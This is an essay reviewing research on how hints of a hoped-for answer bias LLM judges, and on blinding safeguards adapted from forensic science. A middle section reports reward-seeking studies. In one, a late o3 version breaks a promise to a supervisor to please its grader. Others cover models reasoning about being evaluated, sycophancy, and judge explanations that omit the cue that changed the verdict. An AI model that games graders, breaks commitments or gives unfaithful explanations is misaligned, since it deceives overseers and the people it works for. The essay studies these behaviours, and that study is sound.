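An implied hope can affect a model only if the model picks up the implication. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found early signs that models could recognise an unannounced test. The study gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to models from four companies, varying how many questions a model saw at once and starting a new conversation for each batch. As the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable, and less neurotic. On average, its scores shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

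The larger batches let models recognise the test. From five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 could do so 45% of the time. Models that recognised the survey more reliably also tended to show more bias. Larger batches might also have changed the answers because a model that has already given several flattering answers may keep giving them. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, a single question produced roughly the same change as a batch of five.

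These models, which are now long out of date, could infer the nature of a test from indirect clues, and knowing it changed their answers. This isn't quite inferring a hope, because nobody had suggested that the researchers wanted an agreeable model, and the behaviour resembles Weber and Cook's apprehensive participant, who wants to look good, more than their good participant, who wants to help. Word association could also explain the result, since people tend to present themselves well in personality surveys, and a model trained on many such surveys may reproduce the pattern once it recognises one.

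*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, September 2026) distinguishes between a model knowing about an experiment and showing its effect. Bose adapted classic psychology experiments for language models and released 41,904 trials. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented the same task as routine work. Bose also ran each experiment with its textbook material and with invented material of the same structure, which a model is less likely to have memorised. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on scales where 0 means no effect and 100 is the most the design would normally allow.

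| Effect | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a majority that is plainly wrong | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 | about 37 |
| Preferring a sure option more when the wording stresses gains than losses | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 | about 50 |
| Moving an estimate towards a suggested number | 0 | 0 | 95 | 101 | about 49 |
| Continuing a bad project because of money already spent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 |

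The first row comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people working for the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never agreed with them when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but usually did when it was named, giving the correct length in its responses before overriding it to follow the group. Two Llama models almost never conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment, unless it also described them as agreeable.

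"Conformity" is almost an instruction to conform, so word association could explain the first row, but it explains the second less well. That effect requires the model to prefer the sure option when the wording stresses gains and the gamble when it stresses losses, and the experiment's name suggests neither choice. The model must have drawn on some knowledge of how such experiments turn out. The effect was larger with invented material, so the model wasn't just repeating a remembered statistic, although Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

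Naming the sunk-cost experiment, in the last row, however, had no effect on the model's answers, even though it is as well known as the others. The prompt may have made the right choice obvious by saying that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective, but the correct line in Asch's experiment was just as obvious.

Where naming had an effect, the model may have been following instructions. The prompt gave it the role of a participant in a replication, and playing that role could mean behaving as the original participants did. Bose proposes giving a task the wrong name, for example calling a conformity task an anchoring study, to see whether the model follows the label or the task. No one has run that test yet. For now, the results suggest that models make some kind of inference when the prompt includes a statement of what is being tested. There is little evidence that a model will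 act on an expectation it would have to recognise from the structure of the task alone.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

Reading a judge's explanation would be the easiest way to find out why its verdict changed. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether explanations are reliable enough for this. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after each text gave it a made-up date or author, such as 1950, 2025 or an expert.

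GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when the dates were reversed, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. Swapping labels that attributed one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source made an 18-point difference. The two judges' explanations discussed clarity, fluency and completeness but never mentioned a date or an author.

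*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested six judges, most from 2024, and found exceptions. Claude 3 Haiku's choice between stories shifted by 71 points when the dates were swapped, and it never mentioned them. But on factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 46%. Their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points, about as much as those of judges that didn't mention the dates. On stories, Gemma never mentioned the dates, but its verdicts still shifted by 31 points. How often a judge mentions a cue is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the cue affects it.

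These shifts look like learned associations between quality and words such as "recent" or "expert". Nobody in these prompts hoped that the newer text would win, so we can explain the shifts without assuming that models infer a hope or want approval. Associating recency with quality may even be reasonable on a factual question, because an answer from 2025 can draw on discoveries made after a 1950 answer was written, but a date is a much poorer guide to the quality of a short story.

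The explanations' failure to mention the date is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 2025 prompt asked for the verdict first and then for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". The explanation therefore came too late to affect the verdict, and the prompt asked for a merit of the text, which a date isn't. An explanation written this way is more a justification of the verdict than a record of the reasoning behind it.

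*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether labels change a judge's explanation even when its verdict stays the same. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries with the same content, first unlabelled and then with labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The labels could be correct, reversed or replaced with an impressive but meaningless badge. Even when a judge kept its original verdict, it rewrote much of its explanation. Mistral 7B's explanations leaned towards the language of the label in about 43% of these cases and Llama 3.1 8B's in 25% to 35%, while the other three judges stayed at 10% or below. For the two susceptible judges, the meaningless badge had about as much influence as a real label.

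It is uncertain how much the explanations changed. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite. By their formula, two explanations of the same verdict would be closer to opposite than to unrelated, which is hardly credible. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. The verdicts are odd too. When judges answered directly, correct labels moved verdicts only in the direction the labels favoured, but reversed labels moved them very little in the new direction. Judges that followed the meaning of the labels should have reversed as well. They may have reacted more to the presence of a label than to its content, which would be even shallower than word association.

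### Why silence proves little

A trace written before the verdict is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Some traces show the influence openly, as when the tool-using judges confirmed that the work was correct and then deferred to the expert. But a model does a great deal of computation for every word it writes, and a consideration can influence that computation without appearing in the trace, so a trace that omits it is compatible with all three accounts.

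Training provides direct evidence of this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was representing a grader, the automatic process that scores its work. This happened even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

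Researchers can also miss an inference that a model has written down, because they search for the wrong words. Suppose the refund judge writes, "The company has had a difficult quarter, so borderline cases deserve extra care." A search for "hope", "prefer" or "want" finds nothing, although the sentence shows how the hope entered the decision. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tried to predict whether a reasoning model was giving in to a user's wrong suggestion by checking whether its text contained the word "user". This rule was right 50% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance, while the model's internal activity revealed both whether it was leaning towards the suggestion and how strongly. The stakes study also relied on a keyword search.

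Sorting explanations by meaning works better. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a hint in a model's reasoning that led it to omit an expected item from a list, then asked why the item was missing. A second model, which could see the hint, classed each reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. A reply counted as disclosure if it gave the hint's reason in any words. This method solves paraphrase, but it can't detect a consideration that the model never put into words.

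### Looking for the wish inside the model

A trace may omit the cause of a verdict, so some researchers look for the cause in the model's internal activity. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied three small open models on questions that each model answered correctly until a user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They ran each question with and without the opinion, then copied pieces of internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If replacing a piece restored the correct answer, that piece must have carried the user's influence.

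Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 successive layers. At around layer 12, the opinion began to influence the position in the text where the model forms its answer, but the model didn't settle on an answer until layer 17. A small set of attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, carried the opinion to that position. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the influence was spread over more heads.

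Mostly the same heads did this when the question had no lettered options, and when the user described the preferred answer without using any of its words. This is strong evidence against word association, at least for this kind of cue, because the heads carry the answer the user means and not just the words the user types. But the user had still identified an answer, so the model only had to understand which answer the user meant. When the user asked "Are you sure?", which names no alternative, a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. If the models had a general representation of what the user wants, one would expect them to use it under both kinds of pressure.

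Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also found more than one process. They studied 948 situations involving social pressure and proposed three modes of sycophancy. A classifier given only the models' text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the modes separated perfectly in the models' internal activity from layer 14 onwards. Perfect separation is easier to achieve than it sounds when each example has very many measurements, so the finding that the modes also rely on different attention heads is more persuasive. If they are right, there may be no single account of sycophancy in general, since two identical verdicts could have different causes.

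Shapira and colleagues disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models became much less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. If those weights served only to win the user's approval, disabling them shouldn't have had this side effect. None of these studies isolates a representation of an operator's wish from that of a user's belief, so they can't show what happens inside a judge that reads "We are hoping to see most of these claims rejected."

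### Whether training rewards guessing what is wanted

The best support for the approval account comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models are trained on text that describes their own training, including how graders work and what safety tests look like. A model may therefore recognise a task as a test and consider what the grader is checking. Because graders are imperfect, a correct guess about the scoring will sometimes score higher than an honest attempt at the task. Training then reinforces the guessing along with the other behaviour that led to the high score. The model can come to resemble Orne's good subject in this way without having a hidden goal.

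In 2025, Schoen and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's o3 that the company had trained for capability without safety training. They found that the model openly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0% of its transcripts early in training and 20.6% late in training. The increase doesn't show that the model reasoned this way more often because doing so earned reward.

Others read these transcripts differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who call such reasoning "metagaming", consider it useful in many situations and harmless in itself, and say it may be impossible to tell whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical post, questions whether their published examples show metagaming at all. One example comes from a test of what models know about their own situation, which a model could hardly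 answer without thinking about that situation. The post also quotes a statement that successful cheating remained very rare throughout this period of training. If guessing about the grader had helped mainly by exposing flaws in the scoring, one might have expected more such cheating.

Højmark and colleagues avoid arguments over transcripts by changing what the model believes about its grader. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy reads documents in which the two have swapped preferences. Both copies then face the same task with the same prompt, and the measure is

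gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and leadership opposes it − rate when leadership favours it and the grader opposes it

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish. A late version of the o3 model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much smaller for an early version, at 40% and 24%. Late in training, the model also followed the grader's preferences more on neutral matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Its behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so it hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

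The late version sided with whoever it believed was scoring it, as the approval account predicts. Word association can't easily explain this, because both copies read about the same two behaviours and the same two authorities, and only the pairing differed. A model that simply inferred what its developer wanted and followed it should have sided with leadership. But a learned habit of doing whatever graders check would look the same as a desire for approval, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both.

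"Approval" can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between models that want a high score on the current task, models that want training to reinforce each of their actions, and models that want companies to keep using them. A model that wants a high score would have little reason to please a refund firm that doesn't score its verdicts, but one that wants companies to keep using it might have a reason even if nobody scores them.

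It is uncertain how far the o3 result extends to ordinary judge models. The versions tested had no safety training, the tasks involved writing code, and sensitivity to the grader varied widely between models. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in gpt-oss-120B and 2 points in Kimi K2.5. Additional training that taught these models to cheat on tests raised the gaps to 86 and 15 points.

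A failed early version of the method produced perhaps the clearest example of a model inferring an unstated preference. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favoured a certain coding style. The documents did not mention the leadership's preference. In its reasoning, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style. A refund judge would have to make a similar inference to get from "payouts are threatening the department" to "the firm wants rejections". But the researchers had trained this model to please a particular authority, so the example shows that a model can make the inference but leaves open whether an ordinary judge does.

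The researchers put the preferences into training documents partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one transcript, where it noticed the contrast between grader and user and wrote the code the user would prefer. A judge that ignores a stated hope may therefore have inferred both that the operator wants rejections and that someone is checking whether it will resist. Its verdicts would be the same as those of a judge that had inferred nothing. Similar reasoning might explain Claude Sonnet 5.5's extra caution when Wang and Song offered it a bonus.

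The refund firm could still adapt the swap to an ordinary prompt. One version would say that the firm hopes most claims will be rejected and a consumer group hopes most will be approved, and the other would exchange the two hopes. Both versions use the same words for the same verdicts, so a difference in rejections would have to come from who holds which hope. Telling the judge in half of the runs that the firm will never see the individual verdicts would help to separate inferring the firm's hope from seeking its approval. If the swap made no difference, the firm still wouldn't know whether the judge had missed the hope or recognised that it was being tested.

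## Keeping the hoped-for answer from the model

The refund firm doesn't need to know why a sentence expressing its hopes changes its model's verdicts, because it can delete the sentence. But the same prompt may contain other cues, and some carry information the model needs to judge the case. Psychologists and forensic scientists deal with such information by withholding it, delaying it, disguising it or warning people about it. Operators can do the same with models, though some of these methods work much better than others.

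### Blinding the judge

Blinding matters for human assessors in many fields. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Anyone who uses human assessors has to plan the blinding in advance or pay for a second assessor. But a firm that finds a cue in last month's prompts to a model can delete it and have the model judge the same claims again.

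Deciding what to delete takes more thought. A good test is whether the firm's written rules would allow an item to change the verdict.

| Item in the refund prompt | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Refund rules, the claim, order and delivery records | Show it |
| A hope for rejections, a savings target, a threat to the department | Never show it |
| Names of the customer and the seller | Replace them with neutral codes |
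| The customer's earlier claims | Show them only if the rules make them relevant |
| A clerk's remark or a cheaper model's verdict | Hold it back until the judge has recorded its own verdict |

A judge that uses tools can also find the hoped-for answer in the data it opens. If the order database has a column headed "suspected fraud", deleting the clerk's remark from the prompt achieves little. When Brown and colleagues moved their false note from the system prompt into the record of the agent's work, it still had more than half its effect. The firm should therefore give the judge a copy of the data without that column.

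Removing a cue to the operator's preferred answer is the only safeguard that guarantees the cue won't affect the model's judgment. Blinding the model in this way can't correct errors it would make without the cue.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

Operators may prefer to leave the rest of a prompt as it is and add "ignore our preferences". People are bad at following such instructions. In studies of hindsight bias, they can't accurately reconstruct what they would have thought before they learned a fact, even when researchers pay them to try. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether models do better.

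Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither and used "they". Because a model can answer the blinded version without having seen the person's race and gender, they could check how close it came to the answer it would have given without that information. They measured the distance in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", where a shift of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

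| Instruction added to the full version | Average distance from the blinded answer, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blinded answers. Asking them to imagine not knowing did worst, although it describes the goal most exactly. In the last row, the conversation even contained the correct blinded text, and the model only had to judge that text and ignore the original above it.

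The instructions did reduce the average advantage of one group over another, and the rewritten version made it undetectable. A firm that checked only group averages might conclude that the problem was gone, even though individual verdicts had moved further from the blinded ones. For example, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants for one scholarship. When it was instructed to decide as if their gender were unknown, it favoured female applicants by almost three times as much. Some of the added distance may come from the extra text, since the blinded prompts apparently carried no instruction. Large shifts in logits also needn't change a verdict if the verdict was already nearly certain.

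A second experiment is closer to the case of an operator who hopes for a particular answer. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and always included both sides' accounts in full. They changed only which account the prompt called "my side". That label moved the answer towards the user by an average of 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. Instructions hardly reduced the bias in Qwen. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic overcorrected, leaving it biased against the user by 5.9 logits. A refund firm that writes "don't let our hopes influence you" could likewise cause its model to overcorrect and approve too many refunds.

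### Consulting a copy that never saw the cue

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, a procedure they call self-blinding. A model can get the decision it would make without a particular fact by leaving that fact out of the prompt.

On their own, the models used the tool unreliably. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked to decide as if it didn't know them. Its prompts to the copy never stated the person's race or gender, but a third of those it wrote after the "ignore" instruction revealed gender through "he" or "she". Qwen's did so 78% of the time. Some prompts also left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation. In the disputes, both models rarely used the tool.

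When the researchers gave the models the answer from a properly blinded copy, both usually adopted it. On decisions about a person, this brought them closer to their blinded answers than any instruction had, and no group had a detectable advantage. In the disputes, where the copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q", some bias remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, and Qwen showed a similar gap.

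Christian and Mazor take this gap as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had an unbiased answer and overrode it. The data don't establish this, since a model that favoured the user without recognising it would also find the copy's answer less convincing when it went against the user. Their more practical argument is that an override leaves a visible record, whereas a biased verdict from a single request looks like any other verdict.

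The refund firm can avoid overrides by using the copy's verdict as the final one. It still needs only one request per claim, because it doesn't consult the model that has seen the hoped-for verdict. The firm has to prepare the blinded claims itself, though. It can remove fixed fields with ordinary code, but it may need a model to rewrite customers' letters, and that easily goes wrong, as the pronouns showed. Whatever rewrites the letters shouldn't be given the hoped-for verdict either, or it might keep the damaging details and cut the helpful ones.

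### Evidence first, context later

Some information is both relevant and suggestive, so an operator can neither delete it nor safely show it at the start. Forensic DNA analysts have this problem because they must compare a crime-scene sample with the suspect's profile, but an analyst who has already seen the profile may find it in an ambiguous mixture. Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that analysts interpret the crime-scene sample first and write down which genetic markers would include or exclude a person. They would see reference profiles only afterwards, starting with people whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim. The suspect's profile comes last, after the analyst has recorded how common a matching profile would be. A case manager who knows all the facts of the case decides what to test and what the analyst may see.

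Krane and colleagues let analysts revise their first reading if they documented the change. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) argued in *Context Management Toolbox* that this was too permissive, because documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, the analyst also records how confident each initial judgement is. Revising a tentative judgement is easy to justify, but the laboratory may forbid revising a confident one or require a blind review by another examiner.

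A later expansion of the method covers any information an expert might receive. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet for applying the method. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory also moved towards a more linear approach, partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning behind its mistaken fingerprint match in the Madrid bombing case.

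A refund firm could turn these rules into a series of model calls:

1. Sort the information about each claim into what the judge needs, what it must never see and what it may see later. Ordinary code, in the role of case manager, assembles each prompt.
2. Send the rules and the evidence in a new request. Ask for a verdict, a confidence level, the reasons, and a list of facts that would change the verdict.
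3. Save the reply where no later call can alter it.
4. If the confidence is low, collect several more blind verdicts before revealing anything.
5. Reveal the relevant context one item at a time, starting with the least suggestive. The customer's claim history, if the rules make it relevant, comes before the clerk's opinion.
6. Let the judge revise its verdict only if it can name a fact, and send any reversal of a confident verdict to a person or to a fresh judge that knows neither the first verdict nor the clerk's opinion.
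7. Keep the first and final verdicts together. Never reveal the firm's hope at any stage.

The list of facts in step 2 corresponds to the DNA analyst's list of markers. A judge that has written "a delivery photograph showing damage would change this to an approval" has committed to a standard before it receives anyone else's opinion. If the verdict reverses after the clerk's remark and no such photograph has appeared, the firm can see that the clerk's opinion changed it, not new evidence.

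Revealing context after the blind verdict can require a second call for every claim, so a firm that always does this may double its costs. It could save money by revealing context only when the blind verdict is uncertain or the clerk disagrees with it. The firm would have to check past verdicts to decide which confidence levels count as uncertain.

Both proposals are letters that contain arguments for a procedure but no test of it. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied to Krane and colleagues that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, and that if laboratories adopted the policy, nobody would know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues answered that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune to a bias so common elsewhere. The refund firm can test the procedure by running the same claims with the context first and with the evidence first, then comparing the errors.

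A related safeguard, the evidence line-up, disguises the expected answer instead of delaying it. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it as a procedure in which the examiner has to pick the correct reference sample from a set that includes foils. To check whether a customer sent back the right product, the refund firm could show the judge a photograph of the returned item and five product listings. The judge would then choose the listing that matches the photograph without knowing which one the firm hopes it will be.

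### Masking names and adding a reminder

Name masking hides a single detail from a model. Wang and Song tried it on GPT-5.6 Luna, which had labelled people with famous names from memory when the text didn't give the information. Replacing each name with a placeholder eliminated the unsupported labels for occupation, age and country. So did keeping the names and adding a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure, followed by "They are not that figure: label only what the text says about this person."

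The reminder succeeded where Christian and Mazor's instructions failed, perhaps because it corrected a specific mistake. The model only had to treat the famous person's biography as belonging to someone else, rather than work out what its judgment would have been without the name.

Only the reminder caused a measured loss on gender labels, although Wang and Song warn that the safeguards involve trade-offs there. On texts that indicated gender through pronouns, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7%. Wang and Song attribute the drop to excessive caution because the model abstained on 11.2% of texts, up from 8.0%. But that accounts for only 3.2 of the 8.2 points lost. If the accuracy and abstention rates cover the same texts, wrong labels must also have risen, from about 6% to 11%. Masking raised accuracy to 100% in all three models, presumably because the names had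 interfered with their use of the pronouns.

Masking has other drawbacks. Software has to find every name, and a study of how writers portray particular people can't remove their identities. An operator who is unsure whether names matter can run a sample both masked and unmasked, using two requests per item, and compare the results. In Wang and Song's data, such a comparison flagged 12.5% of items for GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with false alarms on 1% or less of the texts that did support a label.

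Wang and Song didn't test either safeguard with the bonus or the threat that had made the problem worse. Masking should still work, because the model can't recall a biography without the name, although a bonus could still lead it to guess. The reminder might be too weak to offset the incentive.

### Warning a judge about other people's verdicts

Brown and colleagues tested four lighter remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which leave the false expert note in the prompt. The guard instruction, a single line, warned the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and told it to reach its own conclusion. The evidence checklist made the judge derive the task's requirements and cite an observed fact for each. The learned skill was a page of advice distilled from the judge's past runs. The sufficiency gate was an extra model call, without tools, that overturned any failing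 verdict that didn't cite a specific fault.

The last column shows the net change in correct verdicts per 1,000 items, calculated from their rates. Without a note, the judge would get 747 of the 1,000 right.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −59 |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | −7 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | −71 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | −27 |
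| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% | −46 |

The one-line warning worked best, but it also removed more than half of the helpful flips. The checklist removed over a third of the helpful flips and hardly any harmful ones, so by this calculation the judge did slightly worse with it than with no remedy. The 18% in the first row is higher than the 11% for Sonnet 4.6 over all items in the main experiment, which suggests a different mix of items or a different way of averaging. The comparison between rows matters more than the exact figures.

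One of Brown and colleagues' examples suggests why requiring a judge to cite evidence does so little. An agent had to answer a question about the cast of several films and cite its sources. For one film, it named the Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't paste the link. The judge passed the work in all three runs without the note, and in the run they describe, it reasoned that the footnote implied the address. With the note, it failed the work all three times because the link was missing. Both verdicts cite the same fact, that the footnote named the page without linking to it, so a rule requiring the judge to cite evidence would accept either.

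The results for the warning and the learned skill are probably optimistic, because Brown and colleagues knew what kind of cue the judge would face when they wrote both. In an appendix, they call the skill blind to the attack and say it names no specific cue. But the skill's text includes the instruction that "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence, which is very close to the note itself. A warning about earlier reviews might do nothing against a savings target or a slanted rubric.

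### Calibration or a blind first verdict

Brown and colleagues conclude that operators should calibrate the judge instead of censoring its prompt. A calibrated judge would treat an earlier verdict as a claim to check and accept it only if its own investigation supported it. They point out that about a third of the helpful flips came from a decisive check that the judge had skipped until the note prompted it. Blinding the judge to the note would lose those corrections. They admit that none of their remedies achieves this calibration, and call achieving it the central open problem.

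Forensic scientists have had a similar argument about blinding. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent objection to it, that context helps examiners reach more accurate decisions. William Thompson, who co-wrote both letters on sequential unmasking, replied by using a mathematical model to show that if irrelevant information lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match, even slightly, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

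A judge benefits more from seeing another verdict when that verdict is more likely to be right. The note in the mitigation trial was wrong about three times in four. If a reviewer were instead right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the judge's, it would wrongly object to about 75 of the judge's 747 correct verdicts in 1,000 cases and rightly object to about 228 of the 253 wrong ones. An unprotected judge that flipped at the same rates as before would then lose 13 correct verdicts and gain 68, a net improvement of 55. The guard instruction would reduce that improvement to about 24, and blinding alone would reduce it to zero.

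If the judge gives its first verdict without seeing the reviewer's opinion, the firm has an independent verdict to fall back on when an objection is baseless, and it can still use good objections to correct mistakes. The firm compares the verdict with the reviewer's opinion. In this example they disagree on about 300 cases, and the judge is wrong in roughly three quarters of them. Those cases are worth a second look, either by a person or by the judge with the objection in front of it. The firm can also measure the reviewer's record, which the judge can't, so it is better placed to decide how much weight an objection deserves.

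The rule for revising verdicts then has to take the place of calibration. It would have stopped the judge that confirmed all 200 customer records from deferring to the expert, because no new fact had appeared. It would have let the judge that found an archived copy of the director's list of favourite films change its verdict. But it could miss a judge that invents a fact, such as the one that decided the agent had worked in the wrong folder, and it would be hard to apply to the footnote, where the judge only reread a fact it already had. Someone who hasn't seen the objection should therefore review any reversal of a confident verdict.

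### When hiding the design misleads a model

Blinding can backfire when a model plays a participant instead of judging a case. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) tested predictions of whether shoppers would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. About 1,000 people answered the same questions, and they bought less as prices rose. When GPT-4o mini played a customer who saw one price and knew nothing of the experiment, it bought most at middling prices and less at both low and high ones.

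The trouble was that the model had to invent everything the prompt left out. When Gui and Toubia asked it to fill in some of the details, a higher price led it to assume that the customer had paid more last time, that competing products cost more and that the item had longer left before it expired. A real shopper's past doesn't change when an experimenter alters a price tag. In the notation of causal inference, the researchers wanted

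P(purchase | do(price))

the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price, but the model could reasonably have answered

P(purchase | price)

the chance of a purchase when the price happens to be that high, with everything that usually goes along with it. A prompt that fits both questions can't get the right answer to both, however good the model is.

Adding detail to the prompt helped only up to a point. Once the prompt stated a competitor's price, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more, making them far more calculating than real shoppers. Gui and Toubia then told the model how the experiment worked, including that the price was random and that each customer saw only one. This improved predictions in every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%.

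The comparison changes two things at once, because the blinded model played a customer while the informed one played an expert predicting customers. Some of the gain may come from the new role. Some may also come from telling the model that prices were random, which reveals that this is a pricing experiment, and the expected result of such an experiment is in economics textbooks. Since real shoppers did buy less at higher prices, the results would look the same whether the model supplied the expected answer or simulated people better.

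Even if the finding holds, it doesn't justify telling a judge what the operator hopes for. Gui and Toubia revealed how the prices were chosen without saying which result they wanted, and an operator can do the same. Suppose the refund firm tests whether its judge is harsher on expensive claims by changing $40 to $400 in otherwise identical letters. The judge may infer that the product is different or the customer more careful. The firm can prevent this by stating what stays the same, or by saying that it set the amounts at random, without mentioning what it expects to find. In ordinary use, where the claims are real and the records complete, the judge has far fewer missing details to fill in.

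### Hints that survive in a blinded prompt

An operator can delete every statement of the answer it hopes for and still reveal it through the design of the task. Brown and colleagues mention rubrics written with a particular failure in mind. For example, a rubric for refund claims might list nine signs of fraud and no signs of honesty, or the answer form might have a box for "type of fraud" and none for "reason to approve". The operator can fix the rubric and the form by describing both verdicts in equal detail, and any worked examples need the same balance.

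The choice of cases can also reveal the hoped-for answer. Dror and colleagues list an examiner's expectations from past cases among the sources of bias. If a fraud filter has already selected the claims, a judge that reads 50 of them in one conversation will probably detect the pattern. Sending each claim separately hides the pattern, but it also withholds information that would help with close claims, such as the fact that 80% of the batch is fraudulent. The firm can instead ask the judge for a probability on each claim and account for the fraud rate afterwards by adjusting the threshold.

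Deleting text from the prompt can't remove what a model learned in training. A judge used by a retailer may infer that retailers would rather not pay refunds, even if this isn't in the prompt. Replacing "our company" with "the seller" may help a little. Researchers have the same problem when their hypothesis was in the training data. Bose's results are somewhat encouraging, because gpt-oss-120B showed no conformity on Asch's line test until the prompt named the experiment. But GPT-4 could recognise a personality survey from five of its questions. Researchers testing a famous effect should use new material and leave out its name, but the model may still be able to predict the usual result. Hiding a published finding is even harder when the judge can search the web.

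### Cover stories

When psychologists can't hide that they are running an experiment, they sometimes give participants a false account of its purpose. A refund firm could similarly tell the model judging its claims that they come from a training exercise for new staff, or that the firm only wants to measure the model's speed.

A model rarely needs a cover story. People in a laboratory study want to know why they are there, and they guess if nobody tells them. A model may guess too, but "apply these rules to this claim" is already a complete request, and most requests to models don't explain their purpose.

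Giving the model a false purpose also introduces a new cue. A judge told that the claims are a training exercise might be more lenient because no money is at stake, or stricter because it is setting an example. The firm would have to test the story's effect against a placebo, just as it would for a stated hope. An elaborate story may even raise the suspicion it was meant to prevent, since GPT-5.5 has treated a preference stated in its prompt as a possible test.

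False statements can also make verdicts wrong. Wang and Song's reminder that "They are not that figure" was true of their texts because the texts were invented. In a newspaper archive, a text about Sheryl Crow usually is about the singer, and the same sentence would mislead the model about the person it has to describe. A safer reminder would leave her identity open and say only that labels must be based on the text.

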